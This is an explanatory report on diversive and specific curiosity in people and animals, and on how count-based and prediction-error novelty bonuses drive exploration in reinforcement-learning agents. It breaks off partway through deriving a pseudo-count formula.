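# Diversive and specific curiosity in agents driven by novelty bonuses

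## What are diversive and specific curiosity, and what is a bonus-driven agent?

Diversive and specific curiosity are two motives that lead people and animals to explore. Suppose two customers enter a bookshop. One is bored, with an hour to fill before her train, and she picks up whatever has a striking cover. Her curiosity is diversive because she wants stimulation, which nearly any book can provide, and has no particular question to answer. The other customer left a detective novel on a bus with forty pages to go and wants to find out who did it. He finds a copy, reads the last chapter, and leaves. His curiosity is specific because he wants one piece of information, which most of the books in the shop can't give him, however entertaining they are.

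Psychologists call the curiosity of a bored person browsing for something interesting diversive, and that of a reader who wants to know how a novel ends specific. The distinction is now also used in computer science, where engineers build programs that explore because the learning algorithm gives them extra reward for reaching unfamiliar or badly predicted situations. Many researchers call such programs curious. Whether their curiosity is diversive, specific or neither depends on what the two terms mean and on exactly what the programs are rewarded for.

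### Berlyne's two kinds of exploration

In the 1930s and 1940s, most theories of motivation traced behaviour to biological needs such as food, reproduction and avoiding injury. These theories did not explain exploration well. A hungry rat, for instance, may inspect something new in its surroundings before it eats. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne asked why an animal would seek out stimuli that have no evident biological use. Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish version of his 1966 article in *Science*, gave two separate reasons.

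To choose an action, a brain must let one response go ahead and hold back its competitors, which requires information about conditions inside and outside the body. When that information is missing, incompatible responses interfere with each other and the animal acts badly or not at all. The animal then benefits from seeking the particular information it lacks, and Berlyne called this search specific exploration.

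The other reason to explore is to get the right amount of stimulation. The nervous system of a higher animal copes best with a certain amount of stimulation and challenge. Too much overwhelms it, and a long spell in monotonous surroundings impairs a range of psychological functions. An under-stimulated animal therefore benefits from seeking stimulation of any kind and from any source, as long as it provides the right amount of novelty, surprise, complexity or change. This is called diversive exploration. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) traces the same division to Berlyne's 1960 book *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity*, which distinguished exploring to learn something in particular from exploring to relieve boredom.

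Berlyne also distinguished the two by how they begin. Specific exploration starts from something the animal has already met and only partly understood. Diversive exploration starts without partial information about the things the animal ends up looking at. The man in the bookshop already knows the victim, the suspects and most of the clues, whereas the woman had not thought about canals until she saw the cover.

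Berlyne used the word "curiosity" only for the state that motivates specific exploration. In the English text, quoted in *A shared novelty seeking basis for creativity and curiosity*, he defined it as a "condition of discomfort due to an inadequacy of information". He thought the motives for diversive exploration were quite different.

Ordinary behaviour often mixes diversive and specific curiosity. *Boredom and curiosity* (2024), a review of research on both states, gives the example of a patient in a crowded waiting room who idly turns the pages of a magazine and then follows up an intriguing headline. She probably picked up the magazine out of boredom and kept reading because she wanted to know something specific. The review compares boredom to hunger, which makes an animal leave a place that has nothing to offer, and curiosity to an appetite for a particular dish. Berlyne also did not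 see his division as absolute. He placed science, philosophy and mathematics nearer to specific exploration and the arts and entertainment nearer to diversive, but noted that mathematicians care about pleasing structures and that audiences wonder what is coming next.

### What arouses exploration

Berlyne thought that one family of features was mainly responsible for arousing exploration. He named them collative variables because, unlike brightness, they depend on collating, or comparing, one thing with another. A stimulus is novel compared with what the animal has met before, surprising compared with what it expected, incongruous compared with what usually goes together, and complex when it has many dissimilar parts.

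To test novelty, Berlyne showed people pairs of animal drawings side by side for ten seconds and tracked their eyes. One side showed the same drawing on every trial, while the drawing on the other side changed. Over ten trials, viewers spent less and less time on the repeated drawing and more and more on the changing one. People also looked longer at the more complex of two simple figures, but with much more intricate figures, looking time peaked and then fell as complexity increased. Where it peaked differed a good deal between individuals.

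Berlyne took the concept of uncertainty from information theory, the mathematical study of messages. In that theory, uncertainty grows with the number of possible answers and with how nearly equal their probabilities are. Berlyne tested both factors by showing people literary quotations, each followed by the names of two or three possible authors and the number of schoolteachers, out of 100, who had supposedly picked each one. People were more curious when there were three candidates than two, and when the teachers were more evenly split. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits. Two authors with 50 votes each give 1 bit, two with 90 and 10 give about 0.47, and three with equal shares give about 1.58.

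Berlyne suspected that a single cause, which he called conflict, underlies all these features. Conflict occurs when a stimulus sets off several incompatible reactions at once. He extended the idea to thoughts and predicted that people would be more curious about familiar subjects, which call up more and stronger associations and so leave more room for conflict. When he gave people a list of questions about invertebrates and asked which answers they most wanted, they favoured questions about the animals they knew best. They also favoured questions that surprised them and questions that attributed an unlikely quality to a species. Conflict does not always lead to exploration. Strange things can also frighten an animal into running away, and Berlyne regarded flight and approach as alternative ways of dealing with the same disturbance.

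The collative variables matter to both kinds of exploration, but at different points. In specific exploration, a novel or ambiguous object creates an uncertainty that the animal tries to remove. In diversive exploration, the animal looks for novelty because it has had too little of it. So an observer who sees only that an animal or a program heads for whatever is new cannot tell which kind of exploration it is doing.

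### Perceptual and epistemic curiosity

Berlyne had earlier drawn another distinction, between perceptual and epistemic curiosity, in a 1954 paper. McNary (2024) summarizes the distinction as follows. Perceptual curiosity occurs in both animals and humans. New or ambiguous things arouse it, and looking, listening or sniffing relieves it. Epistemic curiosity, which Berlyne confined to humans, is a drive to know. Puzzling ideas arouse it, and people act on it by asking questions, observing and thinking. Thinking can sometimes settle a question without any new stimulus. By knowledge, Berlyne meant information that a person stores as a structure of ideas and that can guide later behaviour.

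Berlyne thought perceptual and epistemic curiosity were closely related, and his *Science* article treats both as specific curiosity, two varieties of wanting missing information. Later writers, including Kidd and Hayden (2015) in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, turned the two distinctions into axes that cross, which gives four combinations. Someone who squints at a blurred shape to make out what it is shows perceptual and specific curiosity, while someone flicking through television channels shows perceptual and diversive curiosity. The man with the unfinished novel shows epistemic and specific curiosity, and a person who opens an encyclopaedia at random shows epistemic and diversive curiosity. The specific–diversive axis matters most for machines. Ady and colleagues leave the other aside because they say the features of specific curiosity they describe hold for both its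 perceptual and epistemic forms.

### How the words shifted

Kidd and Hayden, like many psychologists, credit Berlyne with the phrase "diversive curiosity". McNary disputes this, writing that Berlyne used "curiosity" only for specific exploration and never changed his mind. Berlyne's 1966 *Science* article supports her, since the term it proposes is "diversive exploration". Following an earlier reviewer, Langevin, McNary traces "diversive curiosity" to a doctoral thesis that H. Day completed in 1965. Day wrote it at Berlyne's university, and Berlyne's article cites it for its findings on complex figures. Day later built a test with separate scores for specific and diversive curiosity, and the phrase caught on even though Day could not show that the test was reliable.

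Byman (2001), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, lists "diversive curiosity" alongside "novelty seeking", "stimulus variation seeking", "sensation seeking" and several other terms, and remarks that researchers have sometimes used them as synonyms and sometimes for quite distinct things. He also reports a proposal by Voss and Keller to use "exploration" for observable behaviour and "curiosity" for the motive behind it. Byman points out that the two do not always occur together, since a person may explore a room because she has lost something in it.

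More recently, the meaning of diversive curiosity has changed as well as its name. Wilson (2024), in *Curiosity and information-seeking behaviour*, quotes a definition from Hardy and colleagues (2017) that links diversive curiosity with "the interest to explore unfamiliar topics and learn something new", and specific curiosity with the desire to reduce uncertainty and close gaps in one's understanding. This definition of diversive curiosity no longer includes boredom. In its announcement of the study, Oregon State University described diversive curiosity as a trait that leads people to gather a large amount of information relevant to a problem, and suggested that employers might measure it when hiring. The older sense is still in use, though. McNary quotes Kashdan and colleagues, who in 2018 explained diversive curiosity by a bored person searching for "something—anything—to boost arousal".

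From here on, this report uses the newer term "diversive curiosity" for the older concept, the search for stimulation or variety as such, typically out of boredom, with no particular thing to find out. Specific curiosity is the drive to find out one particular thing, and it ends when the person or animal has done so. A panel of randomly flashing coloured lights relieves monotony but teaches almost nothing, so it could satisfy diversive curiosity in this sense while disappointing anyone with Hardy's interest in learning something new. Berlyne doubted that the diversive kind deserves to be called curiosity, and some later writers deny it. Using the term here does not settle that question.

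### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The agent is the program that makes the choices, and the term doesn't imply that it has a mind. Everything the agent acts on is its environment.

At each time step, the environment is in some state, which in a maze might be the square where the agent stands. The agent takes an action, such as moving north. It then receives a reward, a number that may be zero or negative, and the environment moves to the next state. Often the agent has access to only part of the state, called an observation, such as a camera image or the picture on a game's screen.

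The agent's task is to collect a large total over time, and the usual way to add up the total is the return:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after $r_{t+1}$ counts for about 0.35 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.90 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Discounting keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends and determines how far ahead the agent's choices take account of consequences.

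An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. The value of a state is the average return the agent gets if it starts there and follows its policy. Suppose that a maze gives a reward of 1 for stepping out of the exit and no reward for any other move, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. For an agent that takes the shortest way out, the square next to the exit has a value of 1, the square before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. An agent that knows these values doesn't need to plan the whole route, because it can move to whichever neighbouring square has the highest value.

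The algorithm starts with guesses and raises or lowers them whenever a step turns out better or worse than estimated. The difference between the outcome and the estimate is called the reward prediction error. This error concerns reward. It is easy to confuse with an agent's error in predicting what it will observe, which the prediction-error bonuses in machine exploration measure.

### Why an agent must explore, and what a bonus adds

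An agent that always takes the action that looks best so far can get stuck with a poor one. Suppose one slot machine pays 1 on every play, and another pays 10 on one play in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. If an agent tries each machine once, there is a four in five chance that the second pays nothing. An agent that only follows its results will then play the first machine forever, earning half as much on average as it could have.

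Researchers call such problems bandit tasks. The difficulty is a trade-off between exploitation, taking the option that seems best so far, and exploration, trying others to learn more about them. Exploring usually lowers reward now and raises it later. Kidd and Hayden describe experiments in which people explored more when they had more choices left, as they should, since they had more chances to use what they learned.

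The simplest remedy is to add a little randomness to the agent's choices. Kidd and Hayden report that people in a bandit task with four options behaved roughly this way, usually but not always choosing the options with higher expected payoffs. This works well with four options but fails when reward is rare and distant. Suppose that the only reward lies behind a sequence of twenty two-way choices and that any wrong choice sends the agent back to the beginning. An agent choosing at random will reach the reward about once in a million attempts. Until it does, every reward it receives is zero, so the algorithm cannot learn which states are better than others.

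A bonus is extra reward that the learning algorithm gives the agent for exploring. In the twenty-choice problem, it might give a small bonus whenever the agent gets further along the sequence than usual, so that learning can begin long before the agent reaches the prize. The algorithm typically adds the bonus to the task reward, with a weight that the engineer chooses, and trains the agent on the sum. It can also train the agent on the bonus alone. In both cases, the agent is a bonus-driven agent.

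Bonuses count toward the return like any other reward, so they also affect the values of states. The agent can therefore learn to cross familiar ground that gives no reward to reach a region where it has been receiving bonuses, which random wandering would rarely achieve. Unlike ordinary reward, bonuses usually fade. The exit of the maze gives a reward of 1 on every visit, whereas a bonus for unfamiliarity shrinks as the agent gets to know the place. One common type of bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state, and another on how badly the agent's model predicted what it then observed.

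People also choose as though they received a bonus for novelty. In an experiment by Wittmann and colleagues, described by Kidd and Hayden, participants chose among four pictures, each with its own average payoff, which they could learn only by sampling. Some pictures were familiar and others were new, but newness was unrelated to the payoff. Participants still favoured the new pictures, and the researchers could express the size of this preference as a novelty bonus added to a picture's expected reward.

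Engineers also call the bonus an intrinsic reward, borrowing from psychology, where an activity is intrinsically motivating if it is rewarding in itself. The analogy is loose because engineers design the bonus, just as they design the task reward. The bonus is intrinsic only in that the algorithm computes it from the agent's own history, such as its past visits or mistakes. Among the well-known results from this general line of work, Ady and colleagues mention a robot dog that shifted the focus of its learning to progressively harder situations, and a program that reached record scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is notoriously hard to explore.

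Bonus-driven agents are in one respect easier to study than animals, because an engineer has written down the rule for what earns them reward. By contrast, Kidd and Hayden note that it is difficult to tell from outside whether a monkey that works for a view of its surroundings wants the view itself or has a hunch that the view will prove useful.

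## Do the two kinds come apart in people and animals?

If diversive and specific curiosity are separate motives, some people should have a lot of one and little of the other, and an experimenter should be able to satisfy one without affecting the other. Psychologists have looked for this difference through self-reports and by putting people in situations where one motive should be stronger. Neuroscientists have looked for it in the brain, partly by recording neural activity in monkeys as they sought new pictures or advance information about a reward.

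### Questionnaires

For a study published in 2003, Jordan Litman and Charles Spielberger gave 739 undergraduates a set of questions about curiosity and ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer in the same way. Questions about wanting to know things formed one group, and questions about wanting new sensory experiences formed another. From the first group Litman and Spielberger built the ten-item Epistemic Curiosity Scale, with one subscale for diversive curiosity and one for specific curiosity.

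In *Being Snoopy and Smart*, Hartung, Thieme and colleagues (2022) explain that people score high on the diversive subscale if they seek out situations that might be interesting, and high on the specific subscale if they explore a situation in order to understand it. Neither description mentions boredom, so someone who is never bored and reads about unfamiliar subjects because she loves them could get the highest score for diversive curiosity. The diversive subscale is therefore closer to the newer sense of the term, an interest in learning something new, than to the search for stimulation.

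Other results from 2003 support the same conclusion. Scores on the scale were very weakly related to sensation seeking, a trait that the psychologist Marvin Zuckerman defined as the pursuit of varied, novel and intense experiences and a willingness to take risks for them. McNary classes sensation seeking as diversive exploration. If she is right, a good measure of diversive exploration should correlate with it. The comparison is rough, though, because Zuckerman's questionnaire asks about illegal drugs and expedition mountaineering, and a person who relieves boredom by reading magazines would score low on it.

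Litman later drew a related distinction between interest, the pleasant wish to discover something new, and deprivation, the nagging sense of lacking a particular answer. When he and Paul Silvia analysed several curiosity scales together in 2006, the interest scales formed one group and the deprivation scales another, but one of the two 2003 subscales did not fit clearly into either group. People's scores for interest and deprivation correlate at about 0.4 to 0.5, which means the two measures share about 16 to 25% of their variation (the square of the correlation). People who report more of one kind tend to report more of the other, but many are high on one and low on the other.

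Researchers sometimes combine the subscales. Hartung and colleagues combined all ten items into one score for 100 students, and the items were consistent enough with each other to justify this. That score correlated at 0.24 with general knowledge and 0.30 with reasoning ability.

Better support for two kinds comes from a scale that psychologists in Japan developed from a separate theory of learning. Among 566 undergraduates, the questions fell into a diversive and a specific group of six items each, and both groups were internally consistent. Nishikawa, Kanai and colleagues (2026) translated the scale in *J-EC Scale in English* and found the same two groups. Because the split appears in both languages and in a separate research tradition, it is unlikely to be a product of one questionnaire. But both groups of questions are about knowledge, so the Japanese scale also doesn't test whether a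 bored person's search for stimulation is a separate motive.

McNary criticizes the scales more broadly. She compared eleven curiosity questionnaires with Berlyne's theory, which all of them cite as a foundation, and judged ten inconsistent with it and one, a scale for novel sensory experiences, partly consistent. Her main objection is that the questionnaires count diversive exploration as curiosity. She also reports that in 2018 Todd Kashdan withdrew one widely used inventory, and half of its successor, because of problems with their validity.

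Part of this dispute is about words, and a scale based on a misreading of Berlyne can still measure something real. McNary also repeats Langevin's more damaging 1971 criticism that researchers never check curiosity scales against real behaviour. Factor analysis shows only that people answer two sets of questions differently. Questions about enjoyment and frustration may get different answers even if a single motive lies behind both.

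Questionnaires that measure boredom directly have not settled the question. *Boredom and curiosity*, the 2024 review by Johannes Seiler and Ohad Dan, reports correlations from about −0.3 to +0.5 between people's general proneness to boredom and their general curiosity. Easily bored people tended to be less curious than others in some studies and more curious in others.

### Pens that might give a shock

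In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan (2016) tested whether people will act to resolve an uncertainty even when they expect to regret it. They left 54 students in a room with ten trick pens, supposedly from an earlier experiment, and said the students could click them to kill time. One group saw red stickers on five pens that gave an electric shock and green stickers on five that did not. The other group saw ten pens with yellow stickers and learned only that some had batteries. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, students with yellow pens clicked about five on average, while students with red and green pens clicked about two red and one green.

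Everyone in the experiment had the same dull wait. Boredom can explain why students clicked any pens, but as Cindi May argued in Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things*, it cannot explain why one group clicked more than the other. She also considered a more mundane explanation, that each student merely wanted to try one live pen and one dead one. With labels, that takes two clicks. Without labels, if half of the ten pens are live, it takes 2.7 clicks on average, because the first few may all be of the same kind.

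In a second study, Hsee and Ruan gave every student ten red, ten green and ten yellow pens, so anyone who wanted to sample both outcomes could do so with one red pen and one green. On average, students clicked about four of the ten yellow pens (42%) and three of the twenty labelled ones (14%).

Uncertainty also attracts people when no shocks are involved. In a third study, students faced 48 buttons that each played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. Students whose buttons mostly had question marks pressed about 39, compared with about 28 for those whose buttons mostly had labels. The students who pressed more felt worse afterwards. In an online study with hidden pictures of unpleasant insects, people uncovered fewer pictures if they first had to predict how they would feel.

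These results rule out the idea that people clicked only to pass the time, with no preference between pens, but they do not fully rule out diversive curiosity. A bored person looks for surprise, and a pen that may or may not give a shock is more surprising than a labelled one. The two explanations differ over what happens after a student clicks a yellow pen and feels the shock. She has nothing more to find out about that pen, so specific curiosity about it should end, but a student who wants excitement might well click it again.

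### Alone with a shock button

A better-known experiment seems to show the effects of boredom. In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked 55 undergraduates to sit alone for 15 minutes and entertain themselves with their thoughts. Each student had already felt a mild electric shock, and 76% had said they would pay money to avoid another. During the 15 minutes they could press a button to receive the shock again, and 25 (45%) did. Most of these pressed it once or twice, but one pressed it 119 times and another 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that people find deliberate thinking so difficult and unpleasant that some prefer pain.

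In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox and colleagues interpret the same data differently. Most students never pressed the button, and only 17% took more than two shocks. Since a shock lasts a second or two, nearly everyone spent nearly all of the time thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had first expected people to enjoy their thoughts, but gave up the idea when the data contradicted it.

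Neither side of this exchange relied on curiosity to make its case, but the experiment gives some reason to consider it. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, note that the students who shocked themselves did not rate the session as more boring than the other students did. In interviews afterwards, most said they were interested in the shock or its effects.

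Eder and colleagues then ran four experiments. They first adjusted the shock for each person until it was slightly painful, because many of Wilson's students had not found theirs unpleasant. They also offered a choice of buttons, since a person who only wants to escape from thinking should choose the mildest distraction, while a thrill-seeker should choose strong or random shocks.

| Experiment by Eder and colleagues | People analysed | Buttons | Gave themselves a shock | Median number of shocks |
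|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | mild, familiar, strong, random | 88.6% | 10 |
| 2 | 59 | the same, each tried once beforehand | 79.7% | 22 |
| 3 | 34 | no shock, mild, familiar, strong | 88.2% | 28 |
| 4 | 91 | familiar only | 59.3% | 1 |

The results fit the escape explanation badly. In the third experiment, people could distract themselves by pressing a button that did nothing, and 88% still gave themselves shocks. In the fourth, Eder and colleagues gave some people pleasant topics of their own choosing to think about and others unpleasant ones. This changed people's moods but had no reliable effect on how many shocked themselves.

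Eder and colleagues conclude that many people were curious about the shocks. Their most direct evidence is the second experiment, in which everyone tried each button in advance. If people press to find out what a shock feels like, letting them find out beforehand should reduce the pressing. The share of people who shocked themselves fell from 88.6% to 79.7%. The paper gives a one-sided p-value of 0.026 for this drop, apparently by treating the first percentage as exact. An ordinary comparison of the two groups (62 of 70 people against 47 of 59) gives about 0.08, so the difference could well be due to chance. The median number of shocks also more than doubled. Finding out what the shocks felt like may have satisfied a few people, but many others plainly had a different reason to press.

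Boredom doesn't explain the pressing well either. People who rated the session as more boring took more shocks in the first experiment (a correlation of 0.31), but in the other three the correlation was close to zero. In the third and fourth experiments, where Eder and colleagues recorded the timing, people pressed most in the first few minutes and less and less after that. Boredom ought to build up over a quarter of an hour in a bare room, so the decline looks more like interest wearing off.

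### Hunger and appetite

The shock experiments show how hard it is to infer a motive from a button press. Seiler and Dan propose a theory that would make this easier, because it assigns boredom and curiosity different causes. They argue that boredom signals that a person's current situation gives her too little information. It drives her to leave that situation for almost any other, much as almost any food relieves hunger. Curiosity, in their theory, comes from a gap in what she knows and draws her towards whatever would fill it.

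Information here means what a person actually takes in. A message that repeats one letter twenty times leaves no uncertainty about the next letter. If the sender chooses at random among twenty letters, the uncertainty is about 4.3 bits per letter, but a reader who cannot make sense of the random letters learns nothing from them. The theory therefore predicts boredom at both extremes, and experiments have found it in both monotonous and highly random surroundings.

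This theory leads to several predictions that could separate the two motives. Boredom should depend on a person's surroundings and hardly at all on what they already know, whereas curiosity should depend on what they know and can arise anywhere, even at an entertaining party. A bored person should accept even unpleasant stimulation, and some evidence supports this, since people will choose to look at disturbing pictures after experimenters have made them bored. A curious person should become more eager as the answer gets closer, which experiments have also found.

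Seiler and Dan also predict that, over time, people who are often bored but seldom curious will learn a little about many unconnected things, while people who are often curious but seldom bored will learn a few subjects thoroughly. They link this to a 2021 study by Lydon-Staley and colleagues of people browsing an online encyclopaedia, in which some readers jumped between very dissimilar articles and others moved among closely connected ones. Seiler and Dan attribute the jumping to boredom and the connected reading to curiosity. But a reader may jump for other reasons, and the list of articles she read does not show what she felt, so they recommend combining behavioural tasks with questionnaires on both states. If people choose a varied option over a monotonous one mainly when they report being bored, boredom is probably driving the choice.

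Seiler and Dan's claim that nobody can be bored and curious at the same moment is a weaker part of the theory. They reason that boredom is unpleasant and curiosity is pleasant, but not everyone agrees that curiosity is pleasant. Berlyne described it as a kind of discomfort, and George Loewenstein, whose 1994 theory Seiler and Dan draw on for the idea of a gap in knowledge, described it as a feeling of deprivation that a person wants to end. If curiosity can itself be unpleasant, how it feels will not reliably distinguish it from boredom, and what causes and ends each state is a better guide.

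### Searching for a better prize

Most laboratory studies of exploration give people a single choice and an immediate result. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, used a task with many steps and a region where events are random. They asked which of three bonuses from machine learning best describes how people explore.

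Each participant saw an image on a screen with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another image. Of the 61 images, six formed a path to a prize and two were traps that sent people back to the start. At the fourth image on the path, one disk led into a region of 50 images. There, one disk always led back to the path and the other two led to another of the 50 at random. Three images represented prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a prize five times.

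The path always led each participant to the same prize, though they didn't know this. The prize was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57 people in the analysis, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17. People who had found the 2-franc prize had good reason to keep looking for a better one, but those who had found the 4-franc prize had no financial reason to.

People with the smaller prizes did search longer and spent more of their time in the random region. Some of those who already had the best prize still kept visiting it. The 2-franc group did not search less in later rounds, although in principle they could have worked out how the region behaved and given up on it. The participants were not simply lost, since 30 of the 57 correctly drew the entire route from the traps to the last image before the prize after the experiment.

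Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted reinforcement-learning agents to the choices. Each agent learned two separate values for every action $a$ in a state $s$. One, $Q_{\text{ext}}$, estimated future prize money and the other, $Q_{\text{int}}$, estimated future bonuses. The agent's preference for an action was a weighted sum of the two:

$$\beta_{\text{ext}}\,Q_{\text{ext}}(s,a) + \beta_{\text{int}}\,Q_{\text{int}}(s,a)$$

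The higher the sum, the more likely the agent is to take that action. If both weights are small, the agent chooses almost at random. The ratio between the weights determines how much the agent values exploring for its own sake relative to money. Three agents differed only in the kind of bonus they received, and a fourth received none.

The three bonuses behave differently in the random region. A novelty bonus is larger for images the agent has seldom seen, and with 50 images there is nearly always one it has seen less than the rest. A surprise bonus depends on how unexpected the image was after that click. It never disappears, because random jumps can't be predicted. Information gain, in this study, is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about where its clicks lead. It falls to zero once the agent has learned that the jumps are random.

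The researchers fitted each agent on two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty described most people's choices best by a wide margin, and information gain came second. The order was the same whether the prize was worth 2, 3 or 4 francs. The novelty agent predicted a person's next click correctly more than 40% of the time in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

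This result matters for models that treat human curiosity as uncertainty reduction, because the agent built to reduce uncertainty was not the best match. It doesn't show that the participants' curiosity was diversive. They had a definite aim, to find a better prize, and going where you have been least is a sensible way to search for something when you have no idea where it is. The experiment varied the size of the prize but not boredom. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their agents, which have about 30 adjustable parameters, as summaries of the data that may not reflect how people think. They also warn that exploration may work differently when there is no reward to look for.

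*Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study from the same research group, used a similar environment without the random region. Novelty again explained people's choices better than surprise or uncertainty did, but the paper suggests that seeking out uncertainty might make more sense for people asked to draw the most accurate map. If so, the exploration that researchers observe depends partly on the task they set. The same people could fit a novelty rule when they are looking for a prize and an uncertainty rule when they want to understand the place.

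In studies that give people more freedom, novelty is only one influence on their choices. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars let people move freely between environments that each contained a noisy but learnable sequence of events. People stayed longer in an environment while their predictions were improving. Their choice of where to go next depended on both how much progress they expected to make and how new the environment looked. In *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) separated novelty from uncertainty about reward in a choice task for children, adolescents and adults. All ages were similarly drawn to new options, but the dislike of uncertain ones grew stronger into adulthood.

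### Evidence from the brain

If novelty and missing information attract people for different reasons, different parts of the brain may be responsible. The clearest evidence comes from monkeys in Ilya Monosov's laboratory. In *A neural network for information seeking* (2019), White and colleagues studied monkeys that were waiting for an uncertain reward and could look towards an object to learn in advance what they would get. The information could not change the reward, but the monkeys wanted it anyway. Neurons in connected parts of the anterior cingulate cortex (a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes) and the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain) became active in anticipation of the information. When the researchers disrupted this network with drugs, the monkeys became less motivated to seek the information.

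Ogasawara and colleagues, in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* (2022), showed monkeys familiar objects, some of which led to a view of a new object. Many neurons in the zona incerta, a small area below the thalamus, responded when the monkeys expected something new, and inactivating this area reduced their search for novelty. The signal predicting novelty came largely from a part of the temporal cortex involved in recognising and remembering objects. Many of the dopamine neurons traditionally associated with reward did not appear to control this behaviour.

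The two studies together suggest that a monkey's brain handles the search for new things differently from the search for an answer about its reward. But their tasks also differed in other ways, since a reward was at stake only in the first and the second relied much more on memory for objects. A monkey may also look for new pictures without being bored. The circuit that Ogasawara and colleagues found might serve diversive curiosity, but it might equally serve the first glance at a strange object that leads to specific curiosity about it.

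Brain scans of people show a similar contrast. According to *Boredom and curiosity*, boredom goes with increased activity in the default-mode network, a set of regions that are active when the mind wanders. Curiosity about a particular answer goes with activity in reward-related areas of the midbrain and in regions that form memories. It's not surprising that brain activity differs between mind-wandering and waiting for an answer. The scans are evidence that the two states differ, but they don't show whether the desire to explore that follows each state comes from one source or two.

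### Could one process produce both?

*A shared novelty seeking basis for creativity and curiosity*, by Ivancovsky and colleagues, argues that curiosity and creativity both come from one novelty-seeking mechanism, which works differently depending on a person's state of mind. On this view, the woman browsing in the bookshop and the man who needs the last chapter would have the same underlying drive, but her state of mind would be broad and his narrow.

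Kou Murayama and colleagues reach a similar position with a different argument in *Process Account of Curiosity and Interest* (2019). They regard curiosity as an everyday concept that may have no precise scientific definition, and they prefer to describe how people acquire knowledge. Learning something new is rewarding, and the reward raises the value of further information, so people look for more. This single loop could explain why idle browsing so easily turns into a determined search. The woman in the bookshop opens a book about canals because she is bored, learns how a lock works, and then wants to know who built the first one.

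Brain imaging gives this view some support. In Wittmann and colleagues' four-picture experiment, people's preference for new pictures, which they had no good reason to favour, was associated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to reward. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* reports that signals for novelty and reward overlapped there. People with higher novelty-seeking scores also showed stronger responses to novelty in the striatum and midbrain. These findings fit poorly with the monkey results, where many dopamine neurons played no evident part in the search for novelty, although the people were choosing pictures for money and the monkeys were not.

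An overlap in reward signals is weak evidence for a single motive. Eating and drinking both feel rewarding, but hunger and thirst are separate motives because food relieves hunger and water relieves thirst. Boredom and curiosity could be tested the same way. If they are separate, an hour of varied entertainment should take away a bored person's urge to browse but leave the man in the bookshop just as eager to know who the murderer is. Telling him the murderer's name should satisfy him but do nothing for a bored person who has never heard of the book. If a single novelty-seeking process produced both, entertainment should also weaken his desire to know the ending.

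Of these studies, the second experiment by Eder and colleagues comes closest to such a test. They first answered a specific question for people by letting them know what each shock felt like. Slightly fewer people then pressed the buttons, but those who did pressed them many times. Two motives would produce roughly this pattern, but the drop was small enough to be chance, and nobody tried the other half of the test by entertaining people first. The evidence so far gives good reason to think that lacking a particular answer motivates people in a way that lack of stimulation alone does not. There is much weaker evidence that two separate mechanisms are responsible, and weaker evidence still that boredom creates a desire of its own, beyond making people readier to act on curiosity they already have.

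## What do count-based and prediction-error bonuses pay an agent to do?

An agent's bonus, unlike a person's motives, is a written formula. Much of the work on machine curiosity builds on four such formulas, which differ in what the algorithm stores, what it computes at each step and what makes the bonus fade.

### Counting visits

The simplest formula needs only a tally. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each state, and whenever the agent enters a state $s$, it adds one to that state's count, $N(s)$. It then gives the agent a bonus of

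$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight the engineer gives to exploration. If $\beta$ is 1, the first visit to a state earns a bonus of 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The bonus shrinks only with visits. It never reaches zero, and it does not recover while the agent is away.

The bonus uses a square root because the average of $N$ measurements typically misses the true value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. An agent that has tried an action $N$ times therefore knows its average result to about that precision. The bonus allows for this possible error by raising the agent's estimate of each action's value, most of all for actions it has rarely tried. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, note that in environments small enough to tabulate, this provably limits how far the agent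 falls short of the best possible behaviour.

The count is therefore a rough measure of how little the agent knows about a state. If an empty room and a room full of unfamiliar machinery are each a single state in the table, the agent receives the same bonus on its tenth visit to either, although it may have learned everything about the first and very little about the second.

### Counting when nothing repeats

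Counts are useless if the agent never sees the same thing twice. In an Atari game, moving one enemy by one pixel produces a new screen, so nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues solved this with a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has seen screens like the current one.

In place of a table, the algorithm stores a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible screen on the basis of the screens so far. At each step the algorithm reads off the probability $\rho$ that the model gives to the current screen. It trains the model on that screen once and reads off the new probability, $\rho'$. If the model were an ordinary tally with $\hat{N}$ sightings of this screen among $\hat{n}$ in total, the first number would be $\hat{N}/\hat{n}$ and the second $(\hat{N}+1)/(\hat{n}+1)$. Those are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

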